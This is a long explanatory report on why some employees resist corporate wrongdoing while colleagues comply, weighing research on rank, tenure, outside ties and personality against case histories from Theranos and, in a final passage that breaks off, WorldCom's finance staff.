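# Why some employees resisted corporate wrongdoing when most colleagues complied

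## What counts as resisting, and four explanations of who does it

Employee resistance to corporate wrongdoing is the refusal, by someone who works for a company, to go along with conduct they know to be illegal, dangerous or dishonest. Management scholars and psychologists have studied it since at least the 1980s, mostly as whistleblowing. Several people usually know about a fraud or a safety failure, but only some of them (between a quarter and a half, in typical surveys) report it. At Theranos, the American blood-testing company that misled patients and investors about what its machines could do, two young laboratory employees, Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung, reported the company while most of their colleagues carried on working. Junior rank, a short time in the job, life outside the company and character could each plausibly explain why some employees resist, but one can argue about as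 plausibly that each has the opposite effect.

### Forms of resistance

In this report, a resister is an employee who knows of wrongdoing and refuses to take part, objects, resigns over it or reports it. A complying peer is a colleague who knows about as much and carries on without objecting. Survey researchers more often use the term "inactive observers" for employees who saw wrongdoing and did not report it. That category is looser, because it can include people who refused an order or quietly resigned.

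Forms of resistance differ in their effects. If an engineer refuses to sign a test report, the company may find someone else who will. A report to someone inside the organisation leaves the decision with people who may have caused the problem. A silent resignation ends the employee's own part without alerting anyone outside. An external report, to a regulator or a journalist, can bring in someone with the power to stop the conduct. Dworkin and Baucus (1998) analysed sixty-three legal cases over wrongful firing. According to the summary in *Making Sense of Whistle-Blowing's Antecedents* (Vadera, Aguilera and Caza, 2009), external whistleblowers tended to be more effective than internal ones in changing their employers' practices, but they suffered more extensive retaliation from employers or colleagues.

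Scholars disagree about how much of this to call whistleblowing. Vadera and her co-authors use Near and Miceli's wide definition from 1985, under which a current or former member of an organisation discloses its wrongdoing to someone inside or outside it who may be able to act. Fischer, Thielmann and Gollwitzer (2024), in *The role of personality in whistleblowing*, prefer a narrow definition that counts only external disclosures the person had no duty to make. Most people who report externally complained internally first, so the narrow definition leaves out everyone who complained internally and then succeeded or gave up. It also leaves out role reports, which people such as auditors and supervisors make as part of their jobs. Yet one of the more consistent findings in the review by Vadera and colleagues is that people who see reporting as part of their role report more. The wide definition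 is better for comparing resisters with complying peers, provided that role reports are counted separately, because an auditor who reports a fraud may have needed no unusual character to do it.

Psychologists also use two related terms. Moral courage is acting on a moral principle despite expecting bad consequences for oneself, and the term covers strangers on a tram as well as employees. A moral rebel is someone who openly refuses, on moral grounds, to do what the rest of the group does.

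### From noticing to acting

In 1985 Dozier and Miceli adapted a model of how bystanders come to help in emergencies and divided the whistleblowing decision into six steps. Fischer and colleagues merge these into four:

1. The employee notices the conduct and judges it wrong.
2. The employee accepts some personal responsibility for doing something about it.
3. The employee looks for possible responses (staying silent, confronting the person, reporting internally, leaving, reporting externally) and picks one.
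4. The employee weighs the benefits of that response against its costs.

They combine noticing and judging because people make moral judgements quickly and intuitively. To explain who resists, it helps to separate the two. One accountant may never see the altered invoice, while another sees it every month and thinks that all companies do this. A theory of courage does not explain why either of them fails to report it.

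People also do not go through the steps in a fixed order. Fischer and colleagues describe an employee who accepts responsibility, cannot think of a way to correct the wrong, and then decides the responsibility was never theirs.

The steps matter because a predictor may work at only one of them. In *Personality processes of everyday moral courage*, Baumert, Mentrup and colleagues (2023) had participants record the norm violations they came across in daily life. Participants recorded 1,965 violations and intervened against 32% of them. People with a general confidence in their own abilities intervened more, because they felt in the moment that they could achieve something. People given to moral disengagement (the habit of excusing oneself from one's own standards) intervened less, because they felt less responsible. These were everyday violations rather than frauds at work, so the 32% is weak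 evidence of how often employees intervene, but there is no obvious reason why the same mechanisms would not apply in companies.

### Rank

Senior employees see more of what a company does, have more influence over it and have less to fear from it. On this view, resisters should come from the upper ranks. Vadera and colleagues find that whistleblowers tend to hold higher positions, earn more and perform better than inactive observers, although several studies find no such difference. Wellman, Mayer and colleagues (2016) argue that observers expect people with legitimate power, the authority that comes with a position, to object to unethical practices, and expect those without it to comply. A junior employee who objects is therefore stepping outside the expected role.

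But senior people also have more to lose, and they may see less wrong in the first place. A researcher interviewed in Ethical Systems' *Why Promotion Is a Moral Hazard* describes high-ranking people as more identified with the group, more responsible for its existing practices and more invested in their own rise. In her studies, people rated the same kind of unethical practice as less unethical when they held higher rank, even in a private survey where they had nobody to impress. If that holds inside companies, higher rank helps people notice a practice but makes them less likely to judge it unethical, so the net effect could go either way.

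Conformity may also be highest in the middle of a status order, an old conjecture that *Middle-Status Conformity* (Phillips and Zuckerman, 2001) revived. People at the top feel secure enough to deviate, and people at the bottom are already outsiders who gain little by conforming, but those in the middle have a membership they could lose. In a company, this would make a department manager more likely to comply than either the founder's old friend or a temporary analyst.

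Prato, Kypraios and colleagues (2019), in *Middle-Status Conformity Revisited*, point out that the theory depends on conditions that people who cite it tend to leave out. The hierarchy has to be stable enough to protect those at the top, yet loose enough that someone in the middle can fall. Those at the bottom also need another audience to turn to, because without one they have good reason to conform more. Prato and colleagues tested a variant of the theory on the conductors of American symphony orchestras between 1918 and 1969, when a German or Austrian origin carried inherited prestige. Among German and Austrian conductors, those of middling achievement conformed most, as the theory predicts. Among all the others the pattern reversed, and those in the middle conformed least. Junior standing may therefore make people freer to speak up if they are well connected, but more likely to stay silent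 if they are not.

None of this research concerned wrongdoing. *Middle Status Conformity* used evidence from Silicon Valley legal services and investment advice, where deviating means departing from what the market expects. Refusing to falsify a result is a different act with different penalties, so applying the curve to employees who face wrongdoing remains conjecture.

### Newness

Newness means having spent little time in the organisation. It is easy to confuse with youth and low rank because a graduate in a first job is new, young and junior, but a fifty-year-old director hired last month is also new.

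The argument for newness comes from research on how corruption becomes ordinary. Ashforth and Anand (2003), in *The Normalization of Corruption in Organizations*, describe three processes that reinforce one another. A first corrupt act becomes routine, the people involved develop justifications for it, and newcomers learn from them to regard it as permissible. Anand said in the University of Arkansas' *Business As Usual* that the behaviour "creeps up on people". Someone who arrived last month has not yet been through this and still judges by the standards of a previous workplace or a university. They also have no past misconduct there to defend, whereas an employee who signed a false figure last year has to admit a fault to object to this year's.

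The same theory, however, implies that organisations try hardest to shape newcomers. *Normalization* (2025) describes how organisations get raw recruits to dispose of bombs, slaughter animals or work in polar research stations. They enclose recruits in a close-knit group, give them an ideology and often raise the demands gradually. The process is largely the same when the aims are bad. So if being new helps employees resist at all, it should help only briefly, and least in companies that absorb recruits fastest.

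Newcomers also lack standing. Social psychologists use the term "idiosyncrasy credits" for the goodwill that members earn by being competent and fitting in, which later gives them room to dissent. A new employee has hardly any, knows the internal channels poorly and feels less attached to the firm. Vadera and colleagues conclude from this that newness may affect where people report more than whether they do. The evidence tends to support this. In Dworkin and Baucus's legal cases, the external whistleblowers had shorter service. Among American federal employees, who mostly reported to their supervisors, Miceli and Near found that those with longer service were more likely to report. Five other studies in the review found no significant relationship. The legal cases are also all disputes over firing, so they don't show how many new employees kept quiet and kept their jobs.

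### Outside ties

Outside ties are relationships, professional duties, savings or job prospects that do not depend on the employer. Savings and a second job offer could make being fired less harmful. Friends, relatives and professional bodies could provide a standard other than the company's, which would matter earlier, when the employee is still deciding whether the conduct is wrong. The alternative audience in the theory of middle-status conformity is an outside tie of this second kind.

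The best direct evidence comes from interviews. Henik (2008) studied sixty episodes in which people had either blown the whistle or stayed inactive. She found that role models, partners and other people close to the employee acted as "organizational loyalty disrupters", changing how the employee weighed the downsides and which values seemed to be in conflict. Because her sample included people who did nothing, the finding is stronger evidence than a collection of whistleblowers' memoirs. In a survey of Israeli soldiers, the soldiers' beliefs about what people important to them would want predicted their intention to report much better than their own attitudes did. The same influence may discourage reporting when those people want silence.

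Having a family can encourage or discourage reporting. Vadera and colleagues imagine an employee with two young children who might report wrongdoing to set them an example, or keep quiet because they depend on her salary. They suggest that her choice depends on which of her identities is foremost in her mind when she decides. This is sensible, but it is a weak prediction unless someone measures the identities before the decision.

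Good prospects elsewhere make it easier to resign, but also easier to leave without reporting the wrongdoing, a complication the literature mostly passes over. An engineer with three job offers may take one and say nothing. Outside ties could thus increase departures without increasing reports, and a study that looked only at reports would miss the effect.

### Disposition

Disposition covers a person's lasting traits and values. Traits that might lead someone to resist are honesty, sensitivity to injustice, readiness to take the initiative and low agreeableness. People low in agreeableness don't mind displeasing others, so they should find it easier to displease a boss.

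Fischer and colleagues explain why such traits may not predict much. Honest and agreeable people should be quicker to notice a wrong, readier to feel responsible and more willing to make sacrifices for others. But when choosing a response, they should also consider their colleagues and employer, and so prefer a mild internal complaint to an external report. Fischer and colleagues also cite an experiment similar to Milgram's obedience studies in which more agreeable participants obeyed more.

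Fischer and colleagues collected correlations between whistleblowing and a trait called honesty-humility, and the results are uneven. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, an economic game gave 0.30, which is large for personality research, while a staged laboratory study gave 0.02. The researchers attribute the unevenness to underdeveloped theory, small samples and differences between methods, and suspect that the trait does have real effects. They may be right, but the figures fit equally well with an effect that is small or absent in most settings.

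Selection complicates this further, because considerate people may avoid companies with a bad reputation or jobs that involve dubious work. The employees who witness the wrongdoing would then already be more alike than the general population, and much of the effect of disposition would have come from who took these jobs, before anyone gave an order.

### Situation, allies and chance

The rival view is that none of the four explanations matters much, and that resistance depends on what the wrong is, whether anyone will listen, who else objects and who happens to be in the room. The record favours it in one respect. When Vadera and colleagues sorted the research, they found mixed results for tenure, age, gender, personal morality and attachment to the employer, and fairly consistent ones for situational factors. People report more when the wrong is severe, when supervisors support them and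 when the organisation has a name for responding to complaints. A 2007 survey by the Ethics Resource Center, an American research body, found that 29% of employees who saw misconduct failed to report it in companies with comprehensive ethics programmes, against 61% in companies with none. (Companies that adopt such programmes probably differ in other ways too.)

The effect of allies is less clear. Miceli and colleagues found in 1991 that reporting rose with the number of observers, although each witness should feel less responsible when there are more of them, as with bystanders at an accident. One possible reason is that fellow witnesses can confirm the story. Chance also plays a part, because it affects who has the password, who gets copied into the wrong email, and who is personally harmed. Victims report more often than onlookers.

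Still, the situational findings mostly explain why some companies get more reports than others, or why employees report some kinds of offence more than others. They cannot explain why one person resists and another doesn't when both work at the same laboratory bench, with the same boss and the same evidence. To explain that, defenders of the rival view have to find something that differed in the two people's situations, such as only one having an ally or only one having opened the file.

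### Why known resisters are not enough

Most of what the public knows about resistance comes from the lives of famous resisters, but studying resisters alone, however many, can't show what sets them apart. Suppose a hundred employees knew of their company's wrongdoing and ten resisted, eight of whom had joined within the past year. Whether being new predicts resistance depends on how many of the hundred were new, which biographies of the ten resisters would not show. If eighty were new, then 8 of 80 new employees and 2 of 20 established ones resisted, which is 10% of each group, so being new predicts nothing. If only twenty were new, the rates are 40% for new employees and 2.5% for established ones, and being new appears to matter a great deal.

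Resisters must also be compared with colleagues who knew about the wrongdoing. Comparing them with the whole workforce mostly shows who had access to the evidence. Relying on famous cases introduces another bias, because when an engineer refuses and the manager backs down, there is no story for a journalist to find. Researchers also usually meet resisters afterwards, when years of retaliation and retelling may have changed their temperament and their memory of why they acted.

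A reference group partly solves this problem. In *Personality Characteristics of Morally Courageous Individuals*, Baumert, Sckopke and colleagues (2026) compared groups of morally courageous people with a reference group. Of the six broad factors in the personality model they used, only extraversion consistently distinguished the courageous. A reader of whistleblowers' biographies would have guessed honesty before extraversion. The courageous were also more attentive to moral matters and quicker to anger, cared less about loyalty and authority, and were less socially anxious and less averse to risk. But a reference group settles the matter only if its members faced a comparable situation. Otherwise it includes both people who would have complied and people who were never tested.

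Each kind of evidence has a different limitation. Case histories give the order of events and what each person knew, and court testimony sometimes includes explanations from peers who complied, but these sources can't show how common resistance is. Experiments give everyone the same request, so researchers know exactly who complied and can vary the situation at random, but they can't reproduce what employees have at stake, such as a mortgage or ten years of service. Surveys reach employees who saw wrongdoing at work and did nothing, but they rely on people's own accounts, and many ask only what respondents would do, which is a poor substitute for what they did. A 2005 meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.05 between intending to report and reporting, though from only two studies, compared with about 0.53 in research on other kinds of behaviour. Case files and fraud records contain actual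 reports with real consequences, but only for wrongdoing that came to light. Where a new law protects or pays people who report, these records can also show how much behaviour changes when refusal becomes less risky or better rewarded for much the same group of people.

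## Who resisted and who complied at Theranos

Theranos told investors and patients that its own small machine could run any ordinary blood test on a few drops from a fingertip. The Edison, the only Theranos machine ever used on patients, ran at most twelve kinds of test, and its results were unreliable. Theranos ran the rest on other manufacturers' analysers, altering some to take small samples, and hid this from investors. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Brief for the United States as Appellee* (2023), patients received results that wrongly indicated HIV, an impending miscarriage and late-stage prostate cancer. In 2022 one jury convicted the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, on four counts of defrauding investors but acquitted her of defrauding patients. Another jury that year convicted her deputy, Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, on all twelve counts against him. The Ninth Circuit upheld both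 convictions in its *Order and Amended Opinion* (2025).

Several employees testified under oath at the trials and were cross-examined for days, so their accounts have been tested more than most whistleblowers' stories. They included Erika Cheung and two more senior employees, Adam Rosendorff and Surekha Gangakhedkar. Tyler Shultz did not testify, so what is known of his role comes from his emails, his later accounts and journalism. Ian Gibbons, the chief scientist, died before the public launch, and what is known of his objections comes mostly from his widow and reporters.

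### From first doubts to the newspaper

Cheung joined in October 2013, a few months after graduating from the University of California, Berkeley. She testified that Holmes had left her "star struck" at her interview, according to Fox Business' *Elizabeth Holmes trial*.

Much of her work was quality control. Before testing patients' blood, a technician runs a sample whose correct result the laboratory already knows. If the machine's result falls outside an accepted range, nobody should run patients' samples on it until the problem is fixed.

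Cheung first had doubts when she tested her own blood. Theranos paid employees to donate samples, and whenever she tested hers for vitamin D on an Edison, the result showed a deficiency that conventional machines did not find. In November, a month into the job, she reported that the Edison was failing its vitamin D controls. Balwani wrote back that this was "beyond unacceptable performance", and Holmes asked how fast they could resolve it. Another employee then left out some of the data so that the control appeared to pass, and the laboratory ran the patient's sample on the Edison. Cheung testified that she disagreed with the decision.

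Cheung kept spreadsheets of the problems she found and worked out that about one control in four was failing, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Theranos Whistle-Blower Tells of Being Star-Struck by Holmes*. Swapping one Edison for another did not help, so she concluded that the fault lay in the system rather than in one machine. She testified that staff would delete up to two of the six data points in a test to get the result they wanted, according to BioSpace's *Elizabeth Holmes Trial*. Cheung conceded that laboratories sometimes discard a wild reading, but Theranos had no definition of an outlier and nobody assigned to decide what counted as one.

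In 2011, when Tyler Shultz was still a student, his grandfather George Shultz introduced him to Holmes at his home near Stanford, according to Michigan Public (2022). George Shultz was a former US Secretary of State who became a Theranos director. Tyler Shultz interned at the company and then took a full-time job working on the Edison. He found that his own test results did not match the numbers in the company's validation reports, which are supposed to show that a test works. He reported this to executives several times, and Holmes began to avoid him, according to Boston College's *Theranos Whistleblower Shares His Story*.

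Cheung and Shultz were friends. Cheung complained to colleagues, managers and eventually Balwani, but she left it to Shultz to talk to Holmes because he already knew Holmes. "I just figured he was communicating with her basically," she testified, according to Courthouse News.

On 11 April 2014, after eight months in the job, Shultz emailed Holmes to complain that Theranos had doctored research and ignored failed quality checks. Holmes forwarded the email to Balwani. He belittled Shultz's grasp of basic mathematics and laboratory science and made a disparaging remark about his relationship with his grandfather, according to KFF Health News' *The Man Who First Blew The Whistle On Theranos*. When Cheung raised similar concerns with Balwani in person, he asked what qualified her to do so and whether she wanted to work there. She later told the FBI that he had ordered her to stick to the job she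 was paid to do, processing patient samples.

Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz also raised their concerns with board member George Shultz over dinner at his home. Cheung recalled telling him that what the company told him was "not actually what's going on internally", according to BNN Bloomberg (2021). He did not believe them. Cheung resigned that April, and Tyler Shultz resigned after Balwani's reply.

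In the same year Shultz sent an anonymous complaint to the New York officials who ran a proficiency-testing programme, as Longreads' *Theranos Whistleblower Shook the Company and His Family* (2016) reported. Such programmes are an outside check in which laboratories analyse standard samples and send in their answers. Shultz was the first employee to report the company to a regulator, and Cheung did so later. MassDevice's *Theranos whistleblower testifies to blood analyzer inaccuracies in Elizabeth Holmes fraud trial* placed her report before her resignation, but she testified that she made it in 2015, months after she had left, and her sworn account is the better evidence.

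By then both of them were talking to John Carreyrou of the Wall Street Journal. Carreyrou has said he could not have broken the story without Rosendorff, Shultz and Cheung, and that having the two younger employees as "corroborating sources" was critical, according to Dark Daily's *Theranos Whistleblower Tyler Shultz Celebrates Former CEO Elizabeth Holmes Guilty Verdict* (2022). So the exposure depended on several people resisting separately, and even a well-placed source might have achieved nothing alone.

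Holmes and Balwani soon worked out who the sources were. In a text message in May 2015, Balwani listed "Tyler", "Erika" and "Adam", and Holmes replied, "I know." The company then threatened lawsuits. A man waited all day outside Cheung's new workplace to hand her a letter from Theranos's lawyers, which accused her of defamation and stealing trade secrets. She testified that he seemed to have been following her. Around the same time, she began talking to federal regulators.

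Theranos accused Shultz, too, of leaking trade secrets. Popsugar's *An Update on Theranos Whistleblower Tyler Shultz* quotes his answer, "Fraud is not a trade secret", and puts his legal fees at more than $400,000. Other accounts put them at half a million. He also believed that private investigators were following him. He and his grandfather communicated mainly through lawyers for about a year and a half, according to the Wall Street Journal article excerpted in Super Punch's *Theranos whistleblower was grandson of George Shultz* (2016). They later reconciled.

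Federal inspectors arrived unannounced in late summer 2015, and the Journal published its first article that October. The inspectors found deficiencies that put patients in "immediate jeopardy". At her trial, Holmes conceded that the inspectors' report vindicated the quality-control complaints Cheung and Shultz had brought to her in early 2014.

### Objectors with more rank

Rosendorff, a physician trained in laboratory medicine, had overseen testing at a children's hospital for five years before he became Theranos's laboratory director in April 2013. In August, he emailed Holmes that the device was not ready for the launch in Walgreens pharmacies and raised problems with training and staffing, according to MassDevice's *Former Theranos lab director takes the stand*. He also went to see her about the accuracy of three tests. He recalled that she was trembling, nervous and upset, but not surprised.

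Holmes launched in September regardless. Rosendorff stayed for another fourteen months, growing less concerned with fixing the laboratory and more concerned with protecting himself. Dark Daily reported that he asked Balwani to take his name off the laboratory's federal licence so that he would no longer be legally responsible for it. He forwarded work emails to his personal account in case the government investigated. He considered suing under the American law that lets a private person bring a fraud claim on the government's behalf. He resigned in November 2014 because he felt pressured to vouch for results he had no confidence in, and then became the main source for Carreyrou's reporting. He testified that he wanted to "alert the public", according to ABC 17 News' *Former lab director who helped reporter break Theranos story*.

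According to a summary published by ABI, Holmes's lawyer Lance Wade cross-examined Rosendorff over four days, called him "incompetent" in court and pointed out that he had gone on to direct a laboratory at uBiome, another medical start-up that collapsed amid criminal charges. The Almanac's *Former lab director acknowledges attempts at quality control during time at Theranos* (2021) reported that Wade also spent hours trying to rebut what Rosendorff and others had said about quality control and pressure from management. The defence had a point, since a laboratory director is legally answerable for the accuracy of its tests, and Rosendorff had a motive to blame his superiors. But he wrote his August 2013 email before the launch, when he had nobody to blame and no investigation to fear. His objections were real, though he ran the laboratory for more than a year after making them.

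Gangakhedkar had been at Theranos since 2005 and for a time reported directly to Holmes. In 2013 she emailed Holmes the results of numerous failed Edison tests. She returned from nearly a month's holiday to learn that the company was about to use the devices on patients, according to KTVZ's *Elizabeth Holmes moved ahead with Walgreens rollout despite internal concerns*, and she resigned that September after telling Holmes why. Holmes answered the scientists' worries by saying that she had made a promise to Walgreens and did not have much choice. As far as the trial reports show, Gangakhedkar did not then go to a regulator or a newspaper. But she printed documents and took them with her despite a confidentiality agreement, "to protect myself", according to BloombergQuint's *Ex-Theranos Manager Tells of Unrelenting Pressure From Holmes*. Eight years later she used them when she testified for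 the prosecution, after the judge had given her immunity.

Others left at that point too. The U.S. Attorney's Office wrote that several scientists felt compelled to resign before the launch because the company was going to use unreliable devices on real patients. None of them is well known, and their resignations did not stop the launch.

Gibbons had the longest history of objecting. He was an experienced biochemist whom Theranos hired in 2005. He insisted that its results should match those of commercial analysers, and he reportedly told Holmes in 2006 that the tests were not fit for the public. In late 2010 he confided in Channing Robertson, an old colleague who had recommended him for the job. Robertson told Holmes, and the company dismissed Gibbons. It took him back with fewer responsibilities after several colleagues lobbied for him, and he kept trying to make the technology work. In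 May 2013, just before he was due to give evidence in a patent lawsuit involving Theranos, he took his own life. His widow holds the company responsible. He had also had years of treatment for cancer, and nobody can say how much the company or his illness contributed to his death.

Holmes argued on appeal that Gibbons had told her in 2010 that a later model of the machine could run any test. Prosecutors replied that his presentations from that year described what the machine would be able to do in the future. On either account, Gibbons complained about the technology in private while promising a good deal for it in company presentations, so he does not fit neatly among the resisters or the colleagues who complied.

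The table also includes Kingshuk Das, who directed the laboratory after the inspection. Raising objections was part of his job, because Holmes had hired him to find out what was wrong and respond to the regulator.

| Person and role | Time at Theranos | Outside ties | What they did | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erika Cheung, laboratory associate | 6 months | No family link to the company; friendship with Shultz | Complained to managers, Balwani and a director; resigned; spoke to the press and federal regulators | Legal threat; apparent surveillance |
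| Tyler Shultz, research engineer | 8 months, after an internship | Grandfather on the board | Complained to Holmes and his grandfather; wrote to New York officials; resigned; spoke to the press | Legal fees above $400,000; rift with his grandfather |
| Adam Rosendorff, laboratory director | 19 months | Medical profession; earlier hospital career | Complained to Holmes and Balwani; resigned; spoke to the press | Legal threat; attacks on his competence in court |
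| Surekha Gangakhedkar, senior scientist | 8 years | Not known | Reported failed tests to Holmes; resigned; kept documents | Lost her job of eight years; needed immunity to testify |
| Ian Gibbons, chief scientist | About 8 years | Long earlier career; old colleague close to the company | Complained to Holmes and to Robertson | Dismissal, then a lesser job; later legal threats against his widow |
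| Kingshuk Das, laboratory director | About 2 years, from 2016 | Earlier post at a university laboratory | Told Holmes the Edison was unsuitable for patients | No known retaliation; laid off in 2018 as the company failed |

### Colleagues who carried on

The closest comparison with Cheung is the employee who dropped the data in November 2013. That person worked in the same laboratory and faced the same failed control, but made it pass. Fox Business did not name the employee or give a reason, so it is unclear whether somebody ordered it. Cheung told federal agents that the company ordered laboratory staff to throw out data points, which suggests that the employee was obeying orders more than acting dishonestly on their own.

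Those who complied also had an excuse. Because laboratories do sometimes discard a stray reading, a technician who deleted two data points out of six could regard it as tidying up. Without a definition of an outlier, nobody had to notice when tidying up became falsifying. Ashforth and Anand's account of normalised corruption would predict this, except for the speed, since the practice was already frequent within weeks of the public launch.

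Other colleagues took part in demonstrations for important visitors. According to the Ninth Circuit, guests watched a Theranos machine that they believed was analysing their blood, but it was running an empty programme while staff secretly tested some of the samples on another company's equipment.

Many others knew only a part. The corporate controller knew that Theranos had no revenue in 2012 and 2013, but that doesn't mean the controller also knew what Holmes told investors about it. Holmes discouraged departments from talking to each other, saying this protected trade secrets. Skeet's *A Conversation with Theranos Whistleblower Tyler Shultz* recounts Shultz's description of a company divided between a "carpeted world" of offices and a "tiled world" of laboratories, where people could see how far the products fell short of the promises. It would be unfair to count everyone in the offices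 as a complying peer.

Two of the laboratory directors knew even less than they should have. Lynette Sawyer, a co-director, told jurors that she had never set foot in the laboratory. Sunil Dhawan, who was Balwani's dermatologist, went twice and worked ten hours at most, according to Dark Daily. Neither objected, but for neither is there much sign that they knew what there was to object to. (One might well ask why they accepted the jobs.)

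Some employees complained once it was safe. After the first Journal article, a reporter for Fortune (2016) talked to former laboratory employees, several of whom resented having had to answer to Balwani, who had no background in laboratory science. Some of them may have objected at the time. When an audience member asked why so many people who could have known had done nothing, Skeet replied that nobody can be sure they did nothing, because some may have acted without telling anyone. She added that many did speak up and found it made no difference. Even Holmes's brother took concerns to her, and company lawyers warned her that her advertising claims needed evidence.

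That makes it hard to say how unusual Cheung and Shultz were. If an internal complaint counts as resistance, a good number of people at Theranos resisted, but far fewer took their complaints outside the company. The three people named in Balwani's text are the only employees known to have helped bring the company down while it was still operating at full strength. The main divide at Theranos was between those three and everyone else, including the other objectors.

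### How the explanations fare

Four of the five employees who objected did so when they were fairly new. Cheung objected after one month, Rosendorff after four and Shultz within eight, and about a year after Holmes hired him, Gibbons told her he had doubts. Only two of these four were young, so the pattern has to do with time at the company rather than age. The three who reported outside the company had all worked there for less than two years. The two who had been there about eight years complained only internally, although Gibbons died before the launch and never had to decide whether to report it. This fits the suggestion by Vadera and colleagues that newness affects where people report more than whether they do, but the broader figures on whistleblowers' length of service are better evidence on that question than five people.

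But being new was not enough to make an employee resist. Theranos recruited heavily on campuses, and Cheung remembered a queue out of the door at its stall at a Berkeley careers fair. She and Shultz were almost certainly not the only recent graduates at the company, and some of the colleagues who deleted data points were probably just as new. Without a list of who worked in the laboratory and when they started, nobody can calculate whether new employees objected at a higher rate.

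Theranos only began testing the public in September 2013, so the practice that alarmed Cheung and Shultz was new to everyone. Gangakhedkar had put up with failed prototypes for years, and there was nothing wrong in that, since most prototypes fail. She left when the company decided to use them on patients. Although she was a veteran, she was as new to this wrongdoing as the graduates were, and she had no past part in it to defend. That may matter more than length of service, and it would explain why an employee of eight years and an employee of one month objected within weeks of each other.

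Rank predicts little here, since three of the five who objected before the inspection were senior and two were junior. But rank did affect what people could see. Anyone who ran the controls could count the failures, and the appeals court rejected Balwani's argument that Cheung needed expertise to draw conclusions from them. Other evidence required training to interpret. Mark Pandori, another laboratory director, compared results from the Edison with results from conventional machines and found large differences that, he testified, only an expert would appreciate. He also saw that Theranos ran its proficiency tests on other companies' machines while running patients' samples on its own.

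When Cheung and Shultz, both junior employees, objected, Balwani attacked their qualifications. Holmes's lawyers did the same to Cheung in court seven years later, dwelling on how many of her superiors had advanced degrees. Rosendorff had a medical degree and was the laboratory director, but his objections had little more effect. Theranos staff left him off emails about troubling test results that he thought he should "absolutely" have received. His rank did expose him to legal liability, which gave him a reason to object that Cheung did not have.

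Outside ties have the most complicated record, because Shultz's family both helped him complain and discouraged him from doing so. His grandfather gave him access to Holmes and the board that hardly any other laboratory employee could have had. Skeet believes that Shultz acted partly out of love, wanting his grandfather to see the fraud for himself. But his grandfather sided with Holmes, and his parents, afraid of her power and connections, repeatedly urged him to leave quietly. Shultz has said that he wishes he had gone directly to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the regulator that polices fraud against investors. According to Skeet, Shultz understands "at some level" that his relationship with his grandfather probably influenced his decision not to. That relationship may therefore have delayed a more effective complaint outside the company, even though it helped him complain inside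 it.

Cheung had no relative on the board, yet she did as much as Tyler Shultz. This is the best evidence from Theranos that family connections were not necessary, although she reached George Shultz through Tyler, his grandson, and relied on Tyler to deal with Holmes. She did have one colleague who had seen the same things and agreed with her, and experiments on conformity also suggest that this can make a difference. The employee who dropped the vitamin D data may have had no such colleague, or may not have wanted one.

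Job prospects may also have mattered. Cheung had another employer by 2015, and Rosendorff went on to work at several laboratories. Gibbons was 67, and according to his widow he had little hope of finding another job if he told the truth in the patent case. He also feared that he would harm his colleagues if he was honest and the public if he stayed silent. According to the theory of outside ties, people get stuck when they have strong ties inside a company and poor prospects elsewhere. Gibbons fits that description, but one case is not enough to support the theory.

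There is almost no evidence on whether those who resisted differed in disposition from those who complied. Skeet found Shultz candid and humble, but she met him in 2018, when he was already famous for having been right. Nobody measured anyone's honesty or agreeableness before the launch. What people did over time also suggests that they did not divide simply into the brave and the obedient. Cheung went on working in the laboratory for five months after she first saw a failed control made to pass. Rosendorff ran the laboratory for more than a year after warning that it was not ready. In January 2014, both would have counted as complying.

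### Who was left in the laboratory

Between September 2013 and November 2014, Gangakhedkar and several other scientists left Theranos, followed by Cheung and Shultz, and then Rosendorff. Each left after objecting and finding that it changed nothing. Skeet wrote that the story "is rife with people who speak up and are then fired", and that Shultz described responses to employees' concerns that were retaliatory or could be taken that way.

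A company can become more compliant when objectors leave, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose five people in a laboratory of twenty are willing to object, and four of them leave within a year. If their replacements resemble the original twenty, about one of the four will be willing to object, leaving the laboratory with two potential objectors instead of five. The remaining staff have also seen what happened to those who left, which probably makes them less willing to object.

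Theranos replaced its laboratory director, Rosendorff, a specialist who had objected for over a year, with Dhawan, who was hardly ever there. A director who does not visit the laboratory cannot see the controls failing, so Theranos did not need to find a dishonest one.

Start-ups lose staff all the time, and without departure figures for employees who never complained, it is impossible to say how much faster the objectors left. But this selection would explain how the fraud lasted for years in a building full of scientists, since by 2015 many of those most likely to object no longer worked there.

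Only outside pressure reversed this. After the inspectors found patients in jeopardy, Holmes hired Das, who had run a university laboratory, to review the quality-control data. He told her that the machines had apparently never worked. She blamed failures of laboratory control, not the device, much as she had before. But this time a regulator was waiting for the answer, and Theranos voided every result the Edison had given patients.

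## Resisters in other organisations, from case histories and interviews

Very few of the Theranos employees who complied are known by name, so it is hard to compare them with Cheung and Shultz. WorldCom, an American telephone company, allows a closer comparison. Its finance staff made more than $9 billion of false or unsupported accounting entries between 1999 and 2002, and after the fraud came out, three newly appointed directors investigated it. Their *Report of Investigation* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003) records who was ordered to make the entries, who refused, and who made them instead.

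### Refusals in WorldCom's finance departments

Most of the fraud concerned line costs, the fees WorldCom paid other companies to carry its calls. In 1999 and 2000, headquarters in Clinton, Mississippi, lowered the reported costs by releasing accruals, which are sums set aside for bills that have not yet arrived. When the accruals ran low, it recorded $3.5 billion of running costs as investments, which pushed the expense into later years. The orders came from the chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan, usually in the weeks after a quarter ended. The controller, David Myers, and the director of general accounting, Buford Yates, passed them to the staff who had to make the entries.

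Several people refused such requests. In the spring of 2000 Timothy Schneberger, the director of international fixed costs, refused to release $370 million. He recalled Yates telling him that the request came from "the Lord Emperor, God Himself, Scott", but he would not even give Yates the account number. David Schneeman, acting finance chief of a subsidiary near Washington, refused to release $50 million without an explanation, even after Myers threatened to fly in and book it himself. In early 2001 Dolores DiCicco, vice-president of finance for the wireless division, refused a $150 million request from Sullivan himself and told her staff not to accept orders to book it.

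Steven Brabbs, who ran finance for Europe, the Middle East and Africa from England, went furthest. When headquarters took $33.6 million off his unit's costs, he asked repeatedly for the reason and refused to put the entry in the British company's legal accounts. He flagged the entry in a footnote on a slide he showed the chief executive, Bernard Ebbers. He also told the British office of Arthur Andersen, WorldCom's outside auditor, which passed the concern to its American colleagues, who apparently accepted management's explanation. Brabbs did all this without knowing the entry was fraudulent, and thought headquarters might have made an offsetting entry he couldn't see.

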